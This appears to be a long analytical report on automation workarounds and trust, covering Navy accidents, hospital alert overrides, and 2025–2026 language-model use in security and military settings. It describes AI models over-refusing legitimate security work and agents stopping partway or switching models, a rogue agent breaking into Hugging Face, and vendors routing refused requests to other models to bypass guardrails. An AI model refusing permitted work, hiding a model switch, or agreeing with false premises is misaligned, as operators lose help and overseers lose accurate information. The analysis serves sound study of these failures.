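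The way the standby precaution failed does apply to AI models, most directly to those that can act. Suppose a headquarters lets a model draft and send orders. After a bad order goes out, staff remove its permission to send but let it keep drafting. Weeks later, an officer restores the permission to prepare for an emergency, and every queued order goes out at once. Like the tactical director, the officer would have released something without knowing it was waiting.

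As with the launchers, a workaround for a model's refusals could mislead people by changing the meaning of something they think they understand. This could happen even if the model only answers questions and can't fire a weapon. A frustrated officer might add a standing instruction telling the model to assume that every user is an expert and to leave out warnings. The refusals might stop, but a replacement who didn't know about the instruction could then take the lack of a warning as a sign that a distance was safe.

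Patriot also had no way to question the order to ready the launchers. A language model connected to the same controls could, in principle, reply that the system was in automatic mode with a hostile track open, so the order would cause a launch. It might not, since the models in Chen and colleagues' drug-name experiment often carried out requests that contradicted facts they could recall. Questioning the order would also take time, and a crew facing a real ballistic missile might have only seconds.

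## Case records: other military accidents with distrusted or misread automation

The Patriot standby precaution failed because it changed what an ordinary order did. A backup steering mode had a similar effect aboard the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore on 21 August 2017. Ten sailors died. In three other US Navy accidents, the Stark's crew left automated defences switched off, the Vincennes's crew overlooked correct data, and the Gettysburg's crew didn't know which of its equipment was working.

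### A backup mode that had become normal

The McCain's crew could control the steering and engines from several stations. Two people had to act to move steering from one station to another in the computer-assisted modes, but one person could do it alone in backup manual mode. The written guidance made a computer-assisted mode the normal one, but according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S. McCain Collision*, crews on the McCain and similar ships commonly used backup manual mode.

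Before the collision, two sailors were trying to transfer control of the engines to a second station, the lee helm. Both later said they had meant to transfer only engine control, according to Soule's blog summary of the investigation. But somebody at the lee helm probably took over the steering too. The sailor at the original station could no longer steer, and the bridge team believed the steering had failed.

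The team's attempts to recover made things worse. The two propeller shafts were turning at different speeds, which tightened the turn to port. A sailor then took control at a station in the stern, unaware that the rudder setting there was already 33 degrees to the left, and the rudder swung hard to port. Control changed hands several more times. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision* confirms that the ship never lost steering or propulsion mechanically. The ships collided within three minutes of the McCain's turn, according to the *Final Report* of Singapore's Ministry of Transport.

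According to PassageMaker, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that pressing a single button would have given the bridge team control again and probably prevented the collision. Soule adds that the Navy's qualification standard didn't require sailors to show that they could transfer control between stations.

The NTSB's main conclusions don't establish that the crew distrusted the computer. The NTSB decided that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It named backup manual mode as a contributing factor because of what the mode allowed, and gave no motive for using it. The crew may have distrusted the computer-assisted modes, but they may also have found it quicker for one person, rather than two, to move a control, or have copied what earlier crews did. The collision is therefore better evidence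 about workarounds than about trust.

The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* recommends that these destroyers use computer-assisted steering except in an emergency. That would restore the two-person safeguard, but the guidance already described that mode as normal, and if crews had a practical reason for avoiding it, an instruction alone might not change what they do. A headquarters could have the same problem with a language model. If staff routinely used a more permissive setting to avoid refusals, their commander would learn little about the system in use from a safety test of the official setting.

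### Defences left on standby

The frigate Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987 when an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at it, killing 37 sailors. Iraq was not at war with the United States, and the attack was a mistake. Stark never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure.

The crew had known of the fighter for about an hour. In the redacted investigation report that the U.S. Navy (2018) released, Rear Admiral Grant Sharp found that the officer in charge of the combat centre gave little or no credence to the possibility of an attack. Six minutes before the first missile hit, a sailor asked to radio a warning to the fighter, and the officer replied, "No, wait." Two minutes later the fighter turned towards the ship, and nobody in the combat centre noticed.

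Stark's last defence, a radar-guided gun called the Phalanx that can shoot down missiles automatically, stayed on standby throughout the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might fire at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile. That fear was reasonable because the airspace was full of other countries' aircraft. But in manual the gun needed somebody ready to operate it, and the sailor assigned to it had left the room.

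The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* describes a clearer case of disuse. Stark had a receiver, the SLQ-32, for detecting the radar of incoming missiles. Its main operator had turned off the audible missile alarm and later explained that it went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals. This fits the "cry wolf" effect, though silencing an alarm goes further than responding to it slowly.

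Readers can't confirm from the official report that the alarm was silenced, because the Navy removed most of the findings about the ship's sensors before releasing it. It is also unclear whether the alarm would have sounded if left on. Neither of the receiver's two operators saw a missile warning on the screen, and according to the Institute's account, the software for recognising an Exocet may have been flawed or out of date. The GAO, the US government's audit office, later recommended tighter controls to ensure that the SLQ-32 worked effectively before the Navy bought more. The operator's explanation is still useful evidence of how false alarms lead to workarounds, but it doesn't show that this workaround caused any deaths.

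Other faults are better documented. The Phalanx had been intermittently failing a test because of a badly connected wire. Brindel knew this but did not report it up the chain of command, because a subordinate had said that the gun worked in an override setting and a replacement part was on order. Nobody had reported that the ship's automatic system for detecting and tracking aircraft was also out of order. Each decision may have seemed sensible on board, but commanders elsewhere were relying on a ship with fewer working defences than they thought.

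### Correct data that nobody used

The Stark attack affected how American crews behaved. Commanders in the Gulf received revised rules that emphasised their duty to protect their ships and made clear that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In signal detection terms, this looks like a lower threshold for firing, but the new rules did not help crews tell an attacker from an airliner.

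On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. Seven minutes later, Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which combines Rear Admiral William Fogarty's findings with comments from two officers senior to him.

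The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the airliner correctly and recorded its civilian identification code. But the sailor responsible for identification briefly saw a different code on a separate, awkwardly designed readout. American intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14 fighters. When the sailor selected the airliner's track, the readout began picking up signals near the airport, and it didn't follow the airliner as it flew away, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code. The sailor announced a possible F-14, and another operator added that label to the large display in front of the captain.

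The crew's recent experience made a fighter seem likely. In the previous month, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. But crews chose which aircraft to challenge. In one week that July, at least 1,775 airline flights passed through the area controlled from Oman. A sailor who judged only from past challenges would have badly underestimated how common airliners were.

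In the last minute or so, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, though it was still climbing. Another operator recalled it at 7,800 feet and 445 knots before the launch, when Aegis recorded it at about 12,000 feet and 380 knots.

Two Navy medical officers suggested that the coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts any information that doesn't fit. Fogarty thought this was possible, but also offered a simpler explanation. The coordinator may have read out the aircraft's distance, which was falling, and others may have taken it for the altitude. Or the coordinator may have confused the two numbers on the screen.

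Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* gives a third explanation. It is a weak source, but its explanation partly fits the official timeline. The airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131 early in the flight, and the computer then gave 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier. If the captain asked about 4474, the crew could have truthfully replied that it was descending. Fogarty ruled out a related fault in which two tracks share a number. But the timeline shows an operator selecting 4474 one to two minutes before the captain decided to fire. By then, the number belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew wrongly gave for the airliner. The similar speeds could be a coincidence. If they aren't, the crew believed correct information about the wrong aircraft, and a less confusing numbering system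 might have helped more than training them to resist their expectations.

Whatever caused the false report, the captain's adviser on air threats could have checked it. The officer had served on Vincennes for five years and had the correct altitude available on the console in front of them, but trusted the crew's reports and passed them on. "I had no reason to doubt them," the officer said. The captain was watching the gunboats on the large display, which couldn't show altitude in real time. So misplaced trust in people led to disuse of a working instrument.

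The senior officers disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because even a climbing aircraft could have attacked, and this one was heading for the ship and not answering warnings. Fogarty's findings partly support Crist. They describe altitude as one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, and suggest that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data.

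### If an aid had agreed with the crew

Suppose Vincennes had carried a language model connected to the Aegis data, and the adviser had asked how fast the F-14 was descending. The question contains two false premises. A good model would have replied that the aircraft was climbing and that the system had recorded only a civilian code. An over-compliant model might have given a rate of descent or agreed that the aircraft was attacking.

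A model's agreement would have given the captain one more reason to believe what several people already believed. Crowe noted that three other people had supported the coordinator's report of a descent, but that it wasn't clear whether they had done so independently. A model that repeated the claim in the question would have looked like another independent source, and perhaps a better one, because the crew would have known it had access to the radar data. As in the theory section's example, its agreement would have justified less confidence than it seemed to.

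The model could have done the same harm without being sycophantic. If it had received only the crew's voice reports, it could not have known they were wrong. Even an honest model with good data connections might not have helped, because only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. The adviser didn't glance at a number on the console, and so probably wouldn't have typed a question. An aid that interrupted to warn that the aircraft was climbing would have had a better chance, but it would also have had to avoid the false alarms that apparently led Stark's operator to turn off the sound.

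### An identification system with known faults

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. Houthi forces from Yemen had just attacked the ships with drones and cruise missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Gettysburg also fired at a second F/A-18, but the missile deactivated before impact.

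The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the equipment for telling friends from enemies had repeatedly failed in the weeks before the shootdown. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network the ships and jets used to share information, had become noticeably worse and had regular outages. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system had also malfunctioned several times, and the strike group had done almost nothing about it.

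The crew's confidence in this equipment seems to have depended partly on who was on duty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that operators changed shifts while the jets were returning, and that the new ones didn't know the IFF system was malfunctioning. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, although several other pieces of information should have shown that they were friendly. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that the operators didn't clearly understand which identification functions were working and relied on displays that were less accurate than they assumed. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage shortly before the engagements so that a helicopter could land.

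As with the rifle-mounted device, a reading of "unknown" is evidence of an enemy only if the identification equipment usually recognises friends. If the equipment is broken and recognises none, the reading doesn't help the operator tell friend from enemy. An operator who doesn't know about the fault could therefore see the same display as one who does, but draw a much more dangerous conclusion.

In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy attributed the accident to a lack of joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and too little "forceful backup", which means the cruiser's crew members speaking up when they see a mistake. A Navy statement to Task & Purpose also mentions deficiencies in the IFF equipment and in a system for locating friendly units. These explanations are compatible, because a crew that hadn't trained with the carrier's aircraft would have had more trouble recognising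 them by other means when the equipment failed.

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO blog post, claims that another network for sharing radar data was down, that the ship hadn't reported this, and that the network would have prevented the shootdown. The post is weaker evidence than the Navy's investigation, and the last claim seems too certain. But unreported faults would fit the pattern on Stark.

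Language models can also partly fail without any obvious sign. A model might stop receiving updates on where friendly troops are but keep answering from old positions. An officer on duty when the updates stopped would know to check the positions elsewhere. The officer's replacement might not, unless somebody mentioned the fault at handover or the model showed the age of its data with every answer.

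### The four cases compared

| Case | System fault | Misplaced trust | Disuse | Workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCain, 2017 | No mechanical failure, but one person could move the steering by accident | Not established | Computer-assisted steering, for reasons not established | Backup manual mode as routine |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Radar data correct; separate identification readout misleading | In colleagues' reports | Correct altitude on the console | None identified |
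| Stark, 1987 | Phalanx and automatic tracking both had known faults | In the assumption that the aircraft would fly past | Phalanx on standby | Missile alarm reportedly silenced; override setting for the Phalanx |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF and Link 16 failing for weeks | In displays that were less accurate than they seemed | None identified | None identified |

The table lists what went wrong in each accident, not what caused it. For example, the Phalanx fault probably made no difference to Stark, because nobody took the gun off standby. The four accidents also aren't fully independent. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the reasons for the Vincennes captain's decision to fire, so counting the accidents separately would treat two linked events as separate evidence.

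The cases are more useful for showing how people can misunderstand an aid they have used for months than for studying refusals, which none of the four crews dealt with. A missing IFF reply also gives an operator no answer, but it results from a fault, not a policy.

### What accident records leave out

Investigators studied these events because people had died or a Navy ship had destroyed a Navy jet, so readers cannot calculate from their reports how dangerous any of the practices were. Crews on several destroyers used backup manual mode, and most of their voyages presumably ended safely. An investigator can show how the mode contributed to one collision without knowing whether it made collisions more likely overall.

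The frigate Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, tracked the same airliner. Some of its crew identified the aircraft as a civilian flight, and its captain judged that it was not a threat. But Sides was not in a gunfight and the airliner was not flying towards it, so the better judgement can't be credited entirely to the crew.

Recordings let investigators reconstruct the airliner's climb second by second, but didn't show what the captain and the air-threat adviser had done at their own consoles. For that, investigators had to rely on people's memories, which were sometimes wrong. One supervisor remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away. Fogarty concluded that this was its altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

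Blame also affects what investigators conclude and what the public can read. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent, and he assigned part of the responsibility to Iran. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported the leaked findings as a verdict against the operators. Yet Fogarty also recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large display and making the identification readout follow the selected aircraft. If a design needs those changes, operator error is at best a partial explanation. Crist formally criticised the air-threat adviser for passing on unchecked information, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew the criticism on Crowe's advice.

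A government that investigates an accident may have its own interests to protect. The crew of Vincennes told the airliner by radio that it was approaching a warship in international waters. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* now places the ship inside Iranian territorial waters when it opened fire on the gunboats. The U.S. Navy acknowledges in its *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* that after the McCain collision it published one report but kept others privileged to protect the government in future lawsuits.

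Accident records contain almost nothing about workarounds that succeeded. Keeping a Phalanx in manual may have saved a friendly helicopter on another day, but a safe landing would not have prompted an investigation. A crew that used backup manual mode to recover from a computer failure might have left only a line in a maintenance log. To judge whether that mode did more harm than good, the Navy would need to know how many hours ships spent in it, how often crews transferred steering by accident and how often it helped them recover from a fault.

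## Field observations of overrides and workarounds in hospitals and security teams

Hospitals can count how often doctors override software alerts, which is the kind of count the Navy would need to judge backup manual mode. Prescribing software may warn a doctor that a drug interacts with another of the patient's drugs, that the patient is allergic to it, or that the dose is wrong. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert, and the software records the choice whether or not anything goes wrong afterwards.

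### Overrides of drug alerts

In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of them. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The rate of inappropriate overrides varied far more, from 3.2% to over 90%.

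Overriding an alert is a mistake only if the alert was right for that patient, and most alerts warn of harm that would not have happened. This is the base-rate problem described in the theory section. In an American analysis cited by Pharmaceutical Press, alerts on 279,476 prescriptions probably prevented 402 adverse drug effects, or about one for every 700 prescriptions.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides. In many of them, pharmacists or doctors used patients' records to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. The table shows some of the results. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that those pharmacists or doctors judged inappropriate.

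| Alert and setting | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction, emergency department | 94.0% | 59.6% | 38% |
| Drug interaction, wards of the same hospital | 57.0% | 40.4% | 34% |
| Kidney-related, intensive care | 97.1% | 87.5% | 12% |
| Kidney-related, outpatients | 78.2% | 29.4% | 55% |
| Allergy, inpatients | 83.0% | 96.5% | 3% |

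The emergency department and the wards wrongly overrode nearly the same share of alerts, even though the emergency department's override rate was much higher. For kidney-related alerts, the setting with the higher override rate made far fewer mistakes. The studies used different criteria and sometimes judged only a sample, so the last column is approximate.

A low error rate can still affect many patients. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the system classed as very severe. One combination of anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, set off almost half of the alerts. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, but if that share held for every override, nearly 1,100 prescriptions would have been worth changing in three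 years.

### Whether overriding becomes a habit

The outpatient kidney figures in the table come from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which also compared prescribers. Those who had set off more than 20 of these alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, while the rest overrode 70% on average. This difference could mean that repeated alerts made overriding automatic, or that the first group had more patients for whom the alerts were wrong. The 25 prescribers who overrode most often made slightly fewer appropriate overrides than the others, which is weak evidence for habit.

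Frequent overriding isn't always careless, though. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled 496 overrides by the 62 primary care prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of those overrides appropriate.

People also accept many alerts that fit the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts that used patients' genes to warn about common painkillers. Prescribers overrode 37% of them overall, 60% when the patient had a record of taking such painkillers, and about 4% when there was no such record. Emergency staff overrode three of 75, so working in an emergency department doesn't by itself make people dismiss warnings.

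### Harm after overrides

Few studies track what happens to patients after an override. Five of the 23 studies in the review by Poly and colleagues examined adverse drug effects, and all five found more of them with inappropriate overrides. In intensive care, there were 16.5 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

Accepting the alerts would not have prevented all the extra harm in that sixfold difference. Reviewers are more likely to call an override inappropriate when the patient was already at high risk, and some of those patients would have come to harm anyway. The comparison is better evidence that experts can tell dangerous overrides from harmless ones than of how much harm the alerts could have prevented.

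Despite frequent overrides, the 2024 review *Making Healthcare Safer IV* found moderately strong evidence that computerised prescribing with drug alerts reduces medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents adverse drug events. An aid can evidently be worth having even if people dismiss most of its warnings, because dismissing one takes little time and the prescription still goes through. A refusal is harder to dismiss, because the officer still needs an answer.

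### Barcode checks

In many hospitals, nurses scan barcodes on the medicine and the patient's wristband before giving a drug, to confirm that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are correct. Koppel and colleagues (2008) documented 15 types of workaround and 31 causes, according to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. Some nurses stuck patients' barcodes on computer carts, and some carried several patients' pre-scanned medicines on a cart.

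These workarounds leave a misleading record, because a scan of a barcode on a cart looks like a scan of a wristband but doesn't show that the nurse was with the right patient. Researchers who want to count workarounds therefore have to watch nurses at work, as *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* did with disguised observation in four Dutch hospitals. Incident reports may not give a reliable count either. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* includes a study of nurses who avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as one.

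The causes are often mundane. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review, lists a shortage of working barcodes on drugs and wristbands, poor network connections, inflexible systems and interruptions. A nurse who can't scan a patient's wristband may believe in the check and still need to give the drug. A failed scan is closer to a refusal than a drug alert is, because the nurse has to find another way to finish the task. These causes also suggest that hospitals should fix faulty barcodes before blaming nurses for workarounds.

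### Unapproved AI tools

Clinicians also use AI tools that their employers haven't approved. In December 2025, Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells AI tools for healthcare, surveyed 518 US health workers, half of them administrators and half care providers. Of these, 17% admitted using an unauthorised tool at work, and one in ten had used one for direct patient care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*.

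Of the providers who had used unapproved tools, 45% mainly wanted to work faster and 24% mainly wanted better functions than the approved tools offered. eMarketer reports that about a third of all users mentioned either a lack of approved tools or approved tools that couldn't do what they needed. Refusals are not listed as a separate reason. That last answer might cover tools that refuse clinical questions, but it would also cover tools that lack a function, such as reading scans.

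*Shadow AI goes 'mainstream' in healthcare*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a much higher figure from a Black Book Market Research survey, in which 58% of front-line staff had used a generic AI tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot for work in the past month. Only 136 front-line professionals took part, and some of their employers may have allowed these tools. People may also hesitate to admit breaking a rule, so the true rate of unapproved use could be well above 17%. Neither survey shows how often people went elsewhere because an approved model refused or gave a poor answer.

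### Security teams that changed models

The evidence that refusals lead users to switch models is better in cybersecurity, though it consists of individual accounts. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a rogue agent built with OpenAI's technology broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team first used leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

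Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI providers' safeguards blocked the security team's analysis requests, which contained large amounts of real attack material. The team then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. This also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company. The AI analysis took hours, while such work usually takes days.

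The student defenders in the cyber competition had met the same kind of refusal, but here the company's own systems were at risk. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) quotes a later post by Hugging Face's engineers, who wrote that the safeguards treated "reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". The article identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

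It isn't clear how much time Hugging Face lost to the refusals. Bianco (2026) writes in *The safety penalty* that the change of model delayed the company's response. That is plausible, since the first attempt must have taken some time, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention a delay. The company also has an interest in open-weight models, which it hosts, but it doesn't argue against safeguards on commercial models in the disclosure. It advises defenders to test a model they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident.

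Ng (2026), in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, gives another first-hand account, this time with no attack under way. Ng's team asked two coding agents, running Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to look for security flaws in the team's own software. One stopped partway through, and the other tried to switch to a less capable model. The team finished the review with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Ng was promoting the software under review, an open alternative to commercial agents, and so had a reason to publicise the refusals.

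If there is a deadline, a model that stops partway through a task could be worse than one that refuses at once, because the operator has already spent time on the task. If the system switches to a weaker model instead, the operator still gets an answer but may misjudge how far to trust it unless the system makes the change obvious.

Vetted access could make some of these switches unnecessary. In October 2026, attackers breached an older system belonging to the coding tool OpenCode and kept trying for 48 hours, while its team ran defensive AI agents around the clock. InternetUA's *Чергова діра в безпеці. Хакери зламали консоль OpenCode* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch, presents the attack as an example of how companies without vetted access to less restricted models struggle to defend themselves. The report is weaker evidence than the other two accounts because it doesn't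 describe a particular refusal or change of model.

### From one bypass to a routine

Hospital alerts and model refusals can set off the same sequence. Someone decides that a block is wrong and gets round it, the bypass becomes routine, and eventually it defeats a block that was right. The evidence for each step is uneven:

| Step | Hospital systems | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Someone judges a block to be wrong | Observed in many studies | Observed in first-hand accounts |
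| The person gets round it | Observed, and counted for drug alerts | Observed in first-hand accounts, not counted |
| The bypass becomes routine | Supported by comparisons of prescribers | Companies are building it into products; use not measured |
| A needed safeguard is lost | Observed, though its share of the harm is uncertain | Inferred |

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss ones that could have prevented harm. With language models, a company can automate the workaround before any user forms such a habit. TechTarget reports that security vendors are designing products that automatically send a request to another model when the first declines it. A coalition of 15 vendors has proposed a common design that makes models easy to swap. Another reason to use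 several models is that, in tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks, no single model found more than 40% of the vulnerabilities, and the models' findings overlapped surprisingly little.

Automatically switching to another model after a refusal could nearly eliminate over-refusals, but it would also let more improper requests through. Suppose each of three models independently refuses 20% of legitimate requests and 90% of improper ones. All three would refuse a legitimate request less than 1% of the time but an improper one only 73% of the time, so more than a quarter of improper requests would get an answer. Real models' refusals are partly correlated, so all three would refuse both kinds of request more often than this.

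A doctor who overrides a drug alert has had the chance to read it. If software passes a refused request straight to another model, the operator may never learn that the first model refused, or why. A military officer could miss a warning that a proposed strike was unlawful. Hugging Face and Ng were both asking for legitimate help, and neither reports losing a safeguard in this way, so their accounts are evidence of over-refusal and of the switch to another model that follows it.

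The replacement model may also be more prone to over-compliance. A team that picks a model because it answers still doesn't know whether it will correct a false premise, and may not have time to find out during an incident. This is a good reason to follow Hugging Face's advice and test the replacement in advance, with questions that contain mistakes as well as questions that other models refuse.

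Bianco advises security teams to monitor how often their models refuse. The hospital studies suggest that the rate alone would mislead them, as it would have in the emergency department and the wards. A headquarters could log refused requests and what staff did next, then have legal and weapons experts review a sample, much as pharmacists review overrides. The experts would also need to review a similar sample of answered requests to find cases where a model should have objected but didn't.

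## Documents and reporting on language models in military use, 2025 and 2026

An armed force that has built one model into its classified systems can't switch models as easily as Hugging Face's security team could during an incident. This dependence on one model was central to a 2026 dispute between the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Court filings, contract papers and press reports show what each side feared. They are weaker evidence of how models behaved in operations, because the operations are mostly secret and most of the people quoted had a stake in the outcome.

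### Refusals, contract limits and withdrawal of service

An officer might get no help from a model because the model refuses, the supplier's contract forbids the use, or the supplier has withdrawn the service. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California separated these problems in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), while people arguing publicly about Anthropic often treated them as one.

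| Cause | What stands in the officer's way | Claude on military systems |
|---|---|---|
| Model's refusal | The model declines the request | Anthropic's training can make Claude decline some tasks |
| Contract limit | Terms the customer has accepted | Two banned uses, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing |
| Withdrawal of service | The supplier switches the model off or stops supplying new versions | Anthropic couldn't switch off an installed model, but could presumably decline to supply the next one |

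Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. The equivalent on Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores. A refusal by Claude Gov would therefore probably result from the model's training.

The contract banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and attacks targets without a person making the decision. Neither ban would have stopped the software from answering. Contract limits are the easiest of the three to foresee because a headquarters can read the terms before an operation. The two sides may still disagree about what the terms cover.

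### The missile question

In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that in early December Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help, because of its ban on autonomous weapons, if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence. An Anthropic spokesman called the officials' account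 "patently false" and said that every version of the company's proposed contract allowed missile defence.

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a defence official gave a similar account, but about an intercontinental ballistic missile. In a court declaration, Michael described a meeting on 4 December at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call in real time to get an exception. But according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael also told a podcast that Anthropic had responded to the hypersonic missile example by offering an exception, which supports part of Anthropic's version. Both accounts could be partly true if somebody suggested a phone call in December and the negotiators later put missile defence into a draft. The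 public evidence doesn't settle what Amodei said.

In Michael's podcast example, the military had 90 seconds to respond to the missile. A phone call for permission would be almost useless in that time, for the same reason that the Air Force's permission rule removed Patriot from combat in 2003. But the contract couldn't have stopped Claude from running during those 90 seconds, so a commander could have used it and left any legal dispute until afterwards. Claude might still have refused, and the department could have tested it on missile-defence tasks beforehand to find out whether it would.

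Michael complained more broadly about predictability. Anthropic offered further exceptions, such as one for a drone swarm, but Michael said nobody could foresee every military use of AI over the next 20 years. An unnamed Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

This complaint has some merit, but exceptions mattered only for uses that one of the two bans covered. The contract already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It was unclear whether the bans covered some borderline uses. Michael asked, for example, who could object to a laser that automatically shot down drones above a base full of sleeping soldiers. A clearer definition of lethal autonomous warfare might have settled that case, though not every future one.

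### Two worries about reliability

Michael wanted "a reliable, steady partner" that would not "wig out in the middle". In the memo that justified action against Anthropic, Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation.

The distrust came partly from the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The military used Claude through Palantir, a defence software company. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir about the model's part in the raid, and a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denies having expressed concern. Lin found it undisputed that, before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company had no objection. Michael identified no attempt to interrupt the service.

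After the question from Anthropic's employee, officials no longer felt sure that Claude's developers shared their aims. In Lee and See's terms, the question damaged their trust in Claude's purpose, although its performance had not failed. A low refusal rate would not repair that trust.

Anthropic also argued from reliability, replying that today's leading models "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Amodei said that such weapons would put troops and civilians at risk, and based this view on how Claude behaved in training and testing. He feared that a model would act wrongly with nobody there to stop it. Refusal rates on military tasks would help to test Michael's fear that a tool would fail to act when the military needed it, but they would not measure how often an autonomous weapon would choose the wrong target.

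### The rulings of August and September 2026

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then had Anthropic designated a supply chain risk under two laws. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and several other agencies did so within days. The government, not the supplier, therefore caused the clearest sudden loss of service in the court record. Lin suspended the measures on 26 March.

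On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair hearing, and had misused the law behind one of the designations. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin saw no reason to suspect that a company openly insisting on contract terms would secretly sabotage or subvert a system.

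Lin also examined whether Anthropic could cut off a model that the military was using. Anthropic's own staff gave evidence that an installed model doesn't change, that the company can't access it or shut it down, and that the department tests each new model before using it. The government offered nothing to contradict this evidence. Its lawyers instead argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, but conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

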